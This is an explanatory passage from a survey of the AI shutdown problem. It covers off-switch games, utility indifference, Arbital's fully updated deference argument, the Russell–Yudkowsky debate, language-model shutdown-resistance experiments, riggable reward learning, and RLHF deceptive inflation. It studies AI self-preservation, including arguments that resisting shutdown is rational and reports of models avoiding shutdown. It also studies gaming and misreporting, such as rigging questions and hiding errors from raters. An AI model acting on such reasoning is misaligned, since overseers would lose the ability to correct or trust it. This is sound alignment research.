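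Carey then lets the human order the machine to shut down partway through the risky plan. This doesn't help if the machine decides for itself whether to comply. He assumes the machine expects her to give a random order less than 1 per cent of the time, but its formula implies that a shutdown order must be one of those rare mistakes.

Next he hard-codes the shutdown, so the machine always stops when told to. The human can now order the safe plan and, if the machine starts the risky one anyway, shut it down for a reward of 0. The table compares this with the best she can do without a hard-coded shutdown.

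| Machine's formula | θ | Probability | Reward without hard-coded shutdown | Reward with hard-coded shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | 2 | 1 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong sign | 0 | 5% | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong sign | 1 | 5% | −50 | 0 |
| Average | | | −1.05 | 0.9 |

The improvement disappears if the machine can avoid the point where the human can shut it down. The machine expects to obey any shutdown order, even a mistaken one. If it estimates the chance of a mistaken order at 1 in 200, the button lowers the expected value of a plan worth 54 points by 0.27 points. It will therefore take any detour that loses less than that, and 5 per cent of games will again lose 50 points.

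### Rewarding the machine for shutting down

Carey tries to remove the motive for the detour by changing the machine's reward for being shut down. A large reward makes the faulty machine comply, but it makes the correct machine shut down too. Neither machine is then useful, so the average value is 0.

A subtler method is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. It gives the machine as much reward for shutting down as the machine would have expected from carrying on. Carey first calculates this amount at the point where the human can give the order. Once the machine reaches that point, it has no incentive to resist shutdown, but it might take a detour to avoid getting there. If the detour would slightly lower its expected reward, it stays on the main route and the human can again achieve 0.9. If the detour would slightly raise its expected reward, perhaps because it can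 reuse the button's parts or computing power, it avoids the button and the average is negative again. For the same reason, the machine might build a helper that has no shutdown button.

Designers could instead match the reward to what the machine would receive by avoiding shutdown. The machine would then be exactly indifferent, and nothing would determine what it did. They could add a rule that it defers to the human whenever it is indifferent, but that rule would apply every time its actions affected the chance of shutdown, so it would defer too often for there to be much point in giving it autonomy. Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

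Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a later variant called causal indifference. The machine prepares for both possible instructions but plans as though it could not influence which one it will receive. This gives it a reason not to build helpers that it can't shut down, but no reason to keep the human properly informed. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to convert a goal into one under which a machine shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes the order. It also extends the method to any new agents the machine creates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single reward function with separately ranked objectives.

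### What a shutdown button is for

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, describe a debate over whether a machine ignoring a shutdown order is a feature, as Milli and colleagues see it, or a bug, as Carey does. The two papers are mathematically compatible. Milli and colleagues' theorem, like Theorem 1 of the off-switch game, assumes that the machine's probabilities are right, and Carey shows what can happen when they are wrong. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their version of the off-switch game, which assumes that the human and the robot both know the same prior. They think this is unlikely in real applications.

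Milli and colleagues disagree with Carey about what an order is for. They treat it as evidence about the reward, so a machine that understands the evidence well enough may do better by overruling the person who gave the order. Carey wants a shutdown order to work after everything else has failed, including the parts of the machine that interpret evidence. The theorems cover the case where the true reward function is among those the machine considers, but people would most need the shutdown button when it isn't.

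Carey therefore proposes a small, simple shutdown module that overrides the rest of the machine. Ideally, designers could rigorously verify the module's code. The rest of the machine should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it. He thinks designers could probably meet these conditions within the CIRL framework, so his objection is to relying on reward uncertainty alone.

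His own games suggest that the condition about incentives is harder to meet. Designers can write the override without mentioning the reward function, but a machine's incentive to keep the override depends on that function, which may be wrong.

The module may not stay small either. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that it can be very dangerous for a system to stop controlling a car or an aircraft. It usually needs to hand over control safely to a human or another system, which is much more complicated than cutting the power. Carey and Everitt add that switching off a system achieves little if it has already passed its work to other machines.

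Carey and Everitt also work out what would make a shutdown order protect people. They set three conditions:

- The machine is obedient, which means that it always shuts down when told to.
- The human is vigilant, which means that she orders a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, carrying on would be worse.
- The machine is cautious, which means that shutting it down does no harm on average.

Together these guarantee that the machine does no harm on average. If carrying on would be worse than stopping, the human says so and the machine stops. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping, and stopping does no harm.

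Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that enforces all three conditions, but it needs the human's true utility function to define vigilance and caution. They acknowledge that designers who had that function could simply tell the machine to maximise it. Obedience requires only a definition of shutdown, so it is the most natural of the three to hard-code.

### How far better models and checks can go

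A defender of the proposal can answer that designers should use broader priors, which works well in the dinner example. Suppose the designers include the hypothesis that Maya wants risotto only when her friend comes, but set the odds at a million to one against it. Each risotto order for her friend is *e* times as probable under this hypothesis as under the hypothesis that she always prefers soup. After 14 such evenings, the odds have shifted by a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The designers need only give the true hypothesis some probability above zero. But the robot may serve the friend soup a dozen times while it learns, and a machine whose decisions have irreversible consequences may not get that many chances.

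The same method can repair Carey's game. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the sign in its formula is wrong, and that the human gives a mistaken order one time in 200. When she orders the safe plan, the faulty machine becomes about 91 per cent sure that the risky plan is worth −50, and it obeys her. It would obey even if it initially put the chance of a wrong sign at only about half a per cent.

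Carey replies that a robot prepared for some errors will still fail to accept correction when it has others, such as a mistake in how it discounts the future or classifies actions. He gives an example in which Milli and colleagues' test fails. A robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot performs the bad one whenever it chooses that action. It predicts every order perfectly during the initial period, so it passes the test, and then it performs the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore orders to shut down.

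To rule out every such case, the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Carey expects designers to use approximations instead, and these can also contain errors.

Another defence is to have the machine check whether any of its hypotheses fits the person's behaviour. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's model doesn't include distance from the table, so her pushes look almost random under every reward function it knows. The robot estimates how noisy her behaviour is together with her reward function, and treats a high noise level as a sign that its model is inadequate.

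In the dinner example, Maya orders soup 55 per cent of the time, and the noise level that fits this best is about 5. With that noise level, the odds that she prefers soup fall from 22,000:1 to about 7:1. This confidence is much more reasonable, but the robot will still make soup unless its designers also tell it what to do when its confidence is low.

Two precedents conflict. In the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to defer to a noisier person, but under Milli and colleagues' test, a robot should obey when it can't make sense of a person's orders. The right choice depends on whether she is careless or knows something the robot doesn't, and the robot can't tell which from its estimate of her noise level. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can mistake a missing hypothesis for slight human error. They expect this to happen more often in richer models, where some hypothesis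 will fit almost any single action, and they think only a lot more human input can solve it.

Once a robot knows that its reward model lacks a feature, it can ask a person to teach it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the person guide the robot from situations where the missing feature is strong to ones where it is weak. For the cups, she might move the arm from high above the table down to its surface. In experiments with a robot arm and a user study in simulation, this method needed less data than learning a whole new reward function from demonstrations, and it generalised better. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that people can teach features one at a time before the robot learns the reward. This is a good remedy for missing features, but the robot has to notice the gap and the person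 has to have time to teach it.

None of this shows how common serious errors would be. Carey chose his numbers as an illustration. If *q* is the probability of a sign error, the best average without a hard-coded shutdown is 1.5 − 25.5*q*, which is positive as long as *q* is below about 6 per cent. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues more broadly that the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown in a catastrophe need many more assumptions about the systems' goals, and much more evidence.

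Thorstad examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When the instructions told them to allow it, the rates fell to 2 per cent for o3, 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2 per cent. In a separate test on three leading models, a Google DeepMind team eliminated the resistance by also explaining how to comply.

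Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. That is plausible for these models, but the experiment doesn't test a machine that infers its reward from human behaviour, and no harm depended on whether the models stopped. He also warns that many proposed solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning they make AI systems less useful.

Milli and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much a robot loses by always obeying. A robot that always obeys Maya gives up 0.27 points per evening if its model of her is right, and saves 0.45 if the model has overlooked her friend. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The case for obeying shutdown orders is stronger, because the possible loss from ignoring one is much larger than the possible gain. In Carey's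 game, ignoring a shutdown order gains 2 points if the order was a mistake and loses 50 if it wasn't, so a machine should ignore it only if it is more than 96 per cent sure that the human is wrong, and the faulty machine is that sure.

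## What is left of deference once the machine has learned all it can

Carey's faulty machine ignores a shutdown order because its formula is wrong and it never doubts the formula. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a machine can have a reason to resist even while it is unsure what people want, as long as it expects to find out. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, sets out the argument in detail.

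### From five policies to six

The machine in the example has three candidate reward functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and gives each a probability of one third. No outcome is close to the best for all three. The machine believes that people pursue whichever candidate is true and would do fairly well without its help.

The machine starts to favour U₁ and acts on it. Its programmers then walk towards the shutdown button. They would not do that if U₁ were true, so the machine rules U₁ out and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each.

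Suppose the best outcome for U₂ scores 100 under U₂ and 0 under U₃, while the best outcome for U₃ scores 0 under U₂ and 100 under U₃. The best compromise scores 55 under both. People left alone would score 60 under whichever is true, and continuing to pursue U₁ would score 0 under either.

| Policy | Score if U₂ is true | Score if U₃ is true | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
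| Switch to U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Pursue the best compromise | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Shutting down is the best of these five policies. If *u* is the best compromise, and v₂ and v₃ are what people would achieve alone when U₂ or U₃ is true, the machine prefers shutdown to the compromise whenever

0.5 × U₂(*u*) + 0.5 × U₃(*u*) < 0.5 × U₂(v₂) + 0.5 × U₃(v₃).

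People can be much less capable than the machine and still satisfy this condition, because they know which candidate to pursue. They lose that advantage when compromise is easy. If the only question is whether people want paperclips or staples, filling half the universe with each probably scores better than anything people would do. But a realistic machine would consider far more than two candidates. With 1,000 equally likely candidates that have nothing in common, a machine that divided its resources evenly would score a tenth of a point out of 100, and people would easily do better.

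Arbital then adds a sixth policy, in which the machine avoids being shut down, gathers evidence until it knows which candidate is true, and then pursues that one. This is worth 100 points minus whatever is lost to learning, so it beats shutdown whenever learning loses fewer than 40 points. A longer list of candidates makes the compromise worse, but it doesn't change the 100 points for pursuing the true candidate or the 60 for shutdown. If learning loses 5 points, the machine needs only a 65 per cent chance of identifying the right candidate to match shutdown.

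Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged that a robot with a source of information besides the switch might do this, and they left the case of several decisions in a row for later work.

Scott Alexander retells the argument as a short dialogue in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.) A machine plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it thinks is probably blue. Its programmers point out that if it lets them switch it off, whatever they make instead will at least be the right colour. The machine asks what their favourite colour is. They say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. The machine really was uncertain about what people wanted, but one question removed that uncertainty.

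### Why the machine resists before it has learned anything

Suppose learning takes a year and lowers the machine's score by 5 points, and the programmers reach for the off button on the first day. The machine still assigns U₂ and U₃ equal probability. It resists because staying on is worth 95 points and shutting down is worth 60. Although it doesn't yet know which candidate it will settle on, it can predict that in a year it will judge staying on to have been better in either case.

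An ideal Bayesian reasoner can't expect new evidence to push its opinion in a particular direction, because it would already have moved its opinion that way. So if the machine can see that the evidence will lead it to prefer running the world without interference, it should act on that preference now. According to Arbital, this applies not only to superintelligent machines but also to any machine that can reason about its own future as well as a capable human could, and perhaps to less capable ones.

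This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, under which a robot has a positive incentive to defer only if its plan could turn out either good or bad. Here the machine does not know whether U₂ or U₃ is true, but its plan to stay on and learn is 35 points better than shutdown in both cases, so it is sure that people want it to stay on. Like the assistant that was sure Alice would like her hotel, it has nothing to gain by deferring, and it would lose 35 points whenever the person at the switch mistakenly turned it off.

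### Hiding the answer and changing the prior

One proposed way to preserve deference is to make the machine believe that it can never find out which candidate is true, so that it has nothing to gain by waiting. But deference depends on people's behaviour varying with which candidate is true. If people pursue U₂ when U₂ is true and U₃ when U₃ is true, the machine can learn which is true by watching them.

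Suppose instead that people would do the same thing whichever candidate is true, so that watching them reveals nothing. Leaving the world to them then leads to the same outcome either way. For shutdown to be worth 60, that outcome must score 60 under both candidates. But then the machine could aim for that outcome itself, so 55 would not have been its best compromise.

Making people less reliable does not make deference the better choice. Suppose they pursue the true candidate with probability *h* and the other candidate otherwise. Shutdown is then worth 60*h*. A machine that watches them and pursues whatever they seem to be pursuing gets 100*h*, minus whatever it loses by watching. As long as the machine is more capable than people, it does better to infer their goal from their behavior and pursue it itself than to shut down.

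The remaining option is uncertainty unconnected to human behaviour. The machine then has no reason to defer, because people know nothing it could use. It can't reduce its uncertainty any further, so it treats the average of its candidate reward functions as a fixed goal.

Suppose people's true values are W, which is neither U₂ nor U₃, and the programmers want to add W to the machine's prior. The machine judges this change by the reward functions it already has. If a machine that pursued W would score only 10 points under either of them, compared with 95 without the change, it refuses. The programmers can tell it that its list of candidates is incomplete, but it has no hypothesis under which they are right, so it has to treat what they say as a mistake or as a clue about U₂ and U₃.

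An Arbital entry uses T for the reward function that a machine would settle on, given its prior, after collecting all the evidence it reasonably could. A machine that expects to reach T resists correction much as if its designers had given it T as a fixed goal. The entry says that, for any prior anyone knows how to write down, T is likely to be very far from what people value. It concedes that a rule for learning human values is plausibly much simpler than the values themselves, but says that as of 2017 every formal proposal for such a rule had quickly failed.

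The entry describes a more desirable machine, one that would take its programmers' attempt to shut it down as evidence that all its reasoning about its reward, including its reasoning about that attempt, will reach the wrong conclusion. This belief would be odd because a machine would normally use the attempt to correct its reasoning and then trust the result. The entry compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die in whichever city you choose, whether you stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Some unusual decision theories can represent this kind of situation, but the entry does not claim that any of them yields a machine that accepts shutdown.

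### Russell's replies to Yudkowsky

Alexander's essay includes part of a written debate between Russell and Yudkowsky about this. Russell says the MIRI argument misunderstands his proposal. He says a machine could become certain of a terrible reward function only if its designers gave every alternative a probability of zero, for example by assuming that people want only paperclips in one of three colours. He has in mind a weak prior that gradually converges, with the machine acting cautiously, asking permission and continuing to observe while it can still learn more.

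Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort, which can happen before it is certain. Suppose the machine is 90 per cent sure of U₂. Pursuing U₂ is worth 90 points, and perfect information would raise that to 100, so the machine stops looking once the search would lose it more than 10 points. It then acts with a one in ten chance of being wrong, and it will not accept shutdown for 60 points even though, as Russell rightly says, it is not certain.

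Russell also applies the off-switch game to the sixth policy. Staying on to observe is an action like any other, so a machine that isn't sure people will allow it should announce the action and give them the chance to object. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he asks, "what's the issue?" But a machine can be sure that observing is harmless under every reward function it considers, while people object for a reason that none of those functions includes. Russell's answer works if the machine's prior includes that reason.

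In reply, he asks us to suppose that the prior leaves out the true reward function but includes one that is 0.1 per cent different, meaning that a machine maximising it would give people at least 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had. That would probably still be far better than what people could achieve unaided. By this definition he is clearly right. But the definition measures the difference by the outcome, whereas designers can only try to get the reward function itself nearly right. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, an error in the reward of one state was enough to produce the worst possible result. Yudkowsky thinks that any learning rule anyone can now state will end up so far from human values that maximising its average reward function would destroy everything people care about.

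Alexander objected that assistance games only move the difficulty up a level, since somebody must still write the rules for inferring preferences and get them right the first time. Russell compares this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can do that in their head, but writing down a correct algorithm for it is real progress. Yudkowsky accepts that having an AI learn values is progress over writing them all down. A perfect learning rule would produce what Alexander calls a sovereign, an AI so good that nobody ever needs to stop it, but if the rule were missing a line, the resulting AI would refuse to let anyone add it.

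They also disagree about whether anyone can build such machines. Alexander wrote that nobody knows how to make a modern AI infer rewards in this way, and Russell replied that this is true only of systems based entirely on deep learning. Programs such as AlphaZero still search through possible moves, as older programs did. Yudkowsky agreed that such systems can pursue simple goals in environments their programmers fully understand, but said that nobody knows how to give them goals about things in the outside world. AssistanceZero, which came three years later, supports both Russell and Yudkowsky, because it combines deep learning with search but works only inside Minecraft.

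Alexander doesn't side with either Russell or Yudkowsky. He thinks Yudkowsky's replies make sense if a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct, and Russell's make sense if it couldn't.

### If the true values are in the prior

Ivan Vendrov argues that the problem of fully updated deference is mostly the problem of a bad prior. In the original example, the machine gives people's true values a probability of zero. He supposes instead that the true values are one of the machine's three candidates. If the machine is right that shutdown would be bad for people, then the people trying to shut it down are about to lose 35 points by mistake, and they are better off if it resists. If it is wrong, it has a false belief, and more capable machines should have fewer false beliefs.

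Vendrov thinks two problems remain. One is misspecification. The other is that developers may select systems more for acting effectively than for having accurate beliefs, so a system that reasons carefully about its own uncertainty may lose out to its competitors. He concludes only that this argument is a poor reason to reject reward uncertainty, not that the approach is promising.

Greater capability corrects only some kinds of error. A machine that gets better at reasoning will draw better conclusions from its prior and its model of humans, but it has no reason to replace them. Including the true values in the prior isn't enough if a rival explanation predicts exactly the same behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations of Maya's coffee do. A prior that covers every computable reward function would include the true one, but the designers would still have to specify how each function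 affects what people do.

Paul Christiano accepts much of Vendrov's analysis but thinks the argument about fully updated deference achieves its purpose. Many researchers expect designers to get the prior or the human model wrong, and they want corrigibility as a way to survive the error. The argument shows that uncertainty about the reward does not provide corrigibility in the long run. Designers still need a learning procedure that would give the right answer with unlimited data. Finding one is the easy version of the goal inference problem, which Christiano still considers hard.

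Even someone who thinks the prior is probably fine has reason to want a working off switch. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the machine ends up with the right values, worth 100 points to people, and a 5 per cent chance of a disaster worth −1,000. If the machine resists shutdown in both cases, the average is 95 − 50, or 45, which is less than the 60 people would get without the machine. If they can recognise the bad case in time and switch the machine off, they get 60 in that case, and the average rises to 95 + 3, or 98. Although Vendrov's machine is right to resist in 19 cases out of 20, people would be unwise to build it without a working switch.

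Christiano also mentions the more hopeful possibility that a machine may learn fairly easily that people want to be able to correct it, even if most of their other values are hard to learn. Staying on against people's wishes would then lower its reward directly. In the example, resistance is worth 95 points and shutdown 60, so a penalty of more than 35 points for overriding people would make the machine comply, however much it had learned. But it would then comply because it values human control, and its uncertainty would no longer matter much.

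Thorstad makes a similar point when he criticises a theorem by Elliott Thornley. The theorem assumes that a machine doesn't care whether it has interfered with its shutdown button, only what happens afterwards. Thorstad argues that a machine that cares about respecting human preferences would care whether it had defied a request. He compares such a machine to his dog, which would rather eat whatever it has found in the street but drops it when told to.

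### How much uncertainty has to remain

Defenders of the proposal can also accept that learning erodes deference but hope that enough uncertainty will always remain. Developers could train a machine as far as possible, inspect the preferences it has learned and then deploy it. Whether this works depends on what the machine is still uncertain about. It needs to believe that people might be right to want it off. A machine that can't decide between U₂ and U₃ but is sure that it should stay on has no reason to accept shutdown.

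Suppose staying on is probably 35 points better than shutdown, as before, but there is a probability *p* that it is 50 points worse. If people judge this wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is better than resisting when

(1 − *p*) × 35 × *e* < *p* × 50 × (1 − *e*).

The left side is what the machine would lose when people stop it by mistake, and the right side is what it would save when they stop it correctly.

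| Probability that staying on is harmful | The machine defers if people err less than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13.7% of the time |
| 1% | 1.4% of the time |
| 0.1% | 0.14% of the time |

As the machine becomes more confident, people have to become more reliable at about the same rate for it to keep deferring to them. Few people would have an error rate below 1 in 700 when deciding on a shutdown. If people make fewer errors as the stakes rise, as the noisily rational model assumes, the machine will keep deferring longest where a mistake would be worst.

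People can also warn the machine more than once. Thorstad says that a request to shut down should itself raise a machine's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, especially if people can express how worried they are. If each person errs 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, each request multiplies the odds that staying on is harmful by nine. In the case in the last row of the table, the probability of harm is about 7.5 per cent after two people have asked, and staying on still looks worthwhile. After three, it is about 42 per cent, and the expected value of staying on is −0.9 points, so the machine shuts down.

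This reply is strong if the machine starts with some doubt and regards the warnings as independent. If it thinks all three people read the same alarming article, their warnings would count for little more than one. If it gives no probability to staying on being harmful, no number of warnings would change its mind. Warnings would also have no effect if its hypotheses about people's values all predict the same behaviour, including at the switch. The machine may then be very uncertain about what people value and still learn nothing when they press the button.

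Thorstad therefore wants anyone who predicts catastrophic resistance to defend the further assumption that machines will be badly confused about human preferences, or indifferent to them, even after emphatic warnings. That is fair, and the Arbital entry defends the assumption mainly by pointing to the failure of every formal proposal so far. But Thorstad is assessing the strength of the case for existential risk, whereas a designer who wants to promise that a machine will accept shutdown has to rule out the confusion.

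Some defenders think a sensible reasoner would notice that its hypotheses were inadequate. If the machine puts the chance of a mistaken order at 1 in 1,000, three independent mistakes in a row should happen once in a billion times. After three orders that look mistaken, it would be more reasonable for the machine to suspect that people have a reason it hasn't thought of, and to look for new hypotheses. These defenders also say it is unreasonable to ask for more, because no rational machine could let people change its mind forever without at some point concluding that they were confused.

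The first part of this is good advice for designers, but Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses the machine already has. Designers would have to add a way to detect when those hypotheses fit badly and to invent alternatives, and existing methods can misclassify a missing hypothesis as ordinary human error. As for the second part, people who want a shutdown button need the machine to stop when they press it, whatever it has concluded about them, which doesn't require it to agree with them forever.

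### How far away the limit is

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls uncertainty about human preferences crucial to building provably beneficial AI systems "of arbitrary intelligence". If that is the aim, the proposal has to work for a machine that has learned everything it can. Christiano attributes a more modest position to him, which requires only that cognitive science keep up with AI, so that each generation of machines can safely act on the best prior of its time.

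Machines far from the limit may defer for several reasons. Learning may be slow or take many resources, people may know a great deal that the machines don't, and the machines may be too weak to resist. Arbital lists cases in which a machine with slightly wrong values might not come into conflict with people, such as when its goal is a limited task or when it would lose more from a fight than it could gain. In the example, a machine that expected to lose more than 35 points in a fight would let people shut it down. That reason disappears as machines become more powerful, regardless of their uncertainty.

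Changing preferences may also keep some evidence useful indefinitely. In the repeated games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human's preference can change every round, so the assistant always needs to watch her to find out what she currently wants. But an assistant can keep needing this kind of evidence after it has settled the larger question of how to interpret it. It would then consult people for data but have no reason to let them change how it interprets that data.

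Alex Turner, who had spent two summers working at Russell's centre, reviewed *Human Compatible* in 2019 in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*. He says Russell deals with part of the problem by making sure the prior includes the truth and by letting the machine add features it didn't know about. He doesn't see how this helps with a machine that has no such errors, works out everything a person would do and then stops accepting correction. He allows that this may be fine if the machine can extract the person's true preferences from what it knows. He worries more broadly that the approach needs one component after another to be good enough. For example, the designers have to specify which part of the world is the person to learn from before the machine has formed its own picture of the world. If the machine picks out something slightly different, it may learn the preferences of something that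 isn't a person at all.

Russell's more modest plan, in which each generation of machines uses the best prior of its time, works only if people can replace the old priors. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay from December 2025, notes that engineers ordinarily improve AI systems by testing them, understanding what went wrong and designing a fix, and that a machine without corrigibility generally has an incentive to interfere with this process. A machine that expects its present prior to lead to T would count a replacement as a loss whenever the new prior leads somewhere much worse by the standard of T. Better cognitive science would not give the old machine a reason to let people install the better prior that resulted.

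## Keeping the machine from shaping the evidence it learns from

A machine may be able to avoid correction by influencing what people tell it, without resisting them. If people's answers determine what counts as reward, getting them to name an easy goal can be simpler than achieving the goal they had in mind.

### A leading question

Maya's assistant is planning her holiday. She is equally likely to want a week at the beach or a mountain trek. The assistant is good at arranging beach holidays, so one is worth 10 points if she wants it. It is worse at arranging treks, so a trek is worth only 4 points if she wants that. The wrong holiday is worth nothing.

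The assistant can ask Maya a neutral question, which she will answer truthfully, or it can ask, "Shall I book the beach hotel before the last room goes?", and she will agree no matter which holiday she wanted.

| Question | Expected reward if her answer defines the reward | Expected reward if her answer is evidence of what she wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7 | 7 |
| Leading | 10 | 5 |

An assistant whose reward depends on what Maya says will ask the leading question, because it then always gets the easy goal. An assistant that treats her answer as evidence knows that she would agree with the leading question whatever she wanted, so it would learn nothing from her agreement. It would still book the beach after asking that question, but with a one in two chance of being wrong, so it asks the neutral question instead.

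Assistance games give the machine this second kind of reward, since nothing the players do can change θ. But the assistant relies on its model of the human to know that the answer to a leading question is worthless. Suppose the neutral question takes longer and subtracts half a point, and the assistant believes that only 10 per cent of people who want a trek would give in to the leading question. It then expects 5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 6.8 points from the leading question and 6.5 from the neutral one, so it asks the leading question. When Maya agrees, it becomes 91 per cent sure that she wants the beach. In fact everyone who wants a trek gives in, so the assistant's average reward is 5.

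### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that would protect a machine's learning from the machine's own influence. It describes a learning process as a rule that takes a complete history *h* of actions and observations and gives each reward function *R* a probability.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine the right reward function and the machine's actions affect only how much it finds out about them. Formally,

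P(R given *h*) = Σ P(R given μ) × P(μ given *h*),

where the sum runs over all possible environments μ. This is ordinary Bayesian learning about something the machine cannot change.

The process is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the machine expects to learn is the same whatever it does. The process is riggable when Maya's answer defines the reward, because the neutral question leads on average to an even mixture of beach and trek, while the leading question always leads to the beach. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes still let the machine influence the result.

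Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. A child whose goal is banking gets 10 points for becoming a banker, and a child whose goal is medicine gets 1 point for becoming a doctor.

| What the child believes about the parents | Effect of choosing which parent to ask | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
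| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | Changes the career if they disagree, but the child can't predict how | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | The child chooses its own career | Riggable |

The child follows the same rule in all three rows, and only its beliefs about its parents differ. A proof that a machine's learning is uninfluenceable therefore depends on the machine's beliefs about people. If the child in the first row is wrong and the parents disagree, its choice of parent will decide its career without the child realising it.

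Unriggability guarantees that the machine will never accept a loss that is certain under every reward function it might learn. A riggable process can lead it to accept such a loss. If asking the mother in the last row carries a penalty of 1 point, the child still asks her, because it then gets 9 points as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have been 1 point better under either reward function.

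But an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether a machine will play white or black at chess, and the machine gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. Each colour's victory is still equally likely to become the goal, so the process is unriggable. The machine makes the swap anyway, because it is much easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win.

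Armstrong and colleagues suggest making a learning process uninfluenceable by defining the reward by what would have happened without the machine's influence. They imagine telling a machine to maximise whatever reward function somebody will have put in an envelope an hour from now. The machine can then write its own and put it there. But if designers tell it to maximise the reward function that *would* have been in the envelope if they had never switched it on, forging a note achieves nothing, because the forgery carries no information about that reward function.

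They tested this in a small grid world based on the career example. The agent could walk to the money, to a stethoscope or to either parent, and it lost 0.1 points with every move. The father was closer than the mother. The standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked and valued both careers equally if it asked neither. The counterfactual agent aimed for whatever the mother would say if asked, and the researchers used that same answer to score both agents.

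| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Its score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, although it knows her answer, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Avoids asking and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father because he is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

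The second row is the most worrying for anyone who hopes uncertainty will make a machine ask questions. The standard agent can predict the answer but deliberately stays uncertain, because asking would replace an easy goal with a hard one.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to get much of it right in advance, including the definitions of "asking" and "parent", because people can't repair it later.

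### When raters see only part of what happened

An AI can also learn to exploit what people cannot see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF with raters who see only part of what the AI did. A rater forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the work by its average value under that belief. If the same events always look the same to the rater, RLHF with unlimited data learns this apparent value, and the AI learns to maximise it.

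In a simplified version of one of their examples, an assistant tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 points, and not trying is worth 0. A failure is worth −4 if the log shows the error and −5 if the assistant hides it, because a hidden error is harder for the user to fix. The log is empty both when the assistant hides a failure and when it doesn't try. The rater thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an empty log means a hidden failure, so she values an empty log at −1.

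| What the assistant does | Real average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any error | 1 | 1 |
| Tries and hides any error | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1 |

RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the AI's work looks better to the rater than the best possible AI's work would, and she overestimates its quality by more. Hiding errors would look better to her than showing them unless she believed that at least 80 per cent of empty logs resulted from hidden failures.

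The other failure is *overjustification*, in which the AI gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating its work. Suppose an installation always succeeds and is worth 6 points, but leaves the log empty. The assistant can print a detailed log, but the user would rather not have one, so the value drops to 5. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks it equally likely that the installation succeeded or that the assistant did nothing gives it 3 points, so RLHF favours the detailed log.

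Raters can prevent hidden errors by being more suspicious, but they need to be more trusting to prevent unnecessary paperwork. Telling them to be stricter in every case would therefore replace some of the first failure with the second. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy RLHF prefers isn't actually the best, and the best policy doesn't look best to the rater, the preferred policy must show at least one of these two failures.

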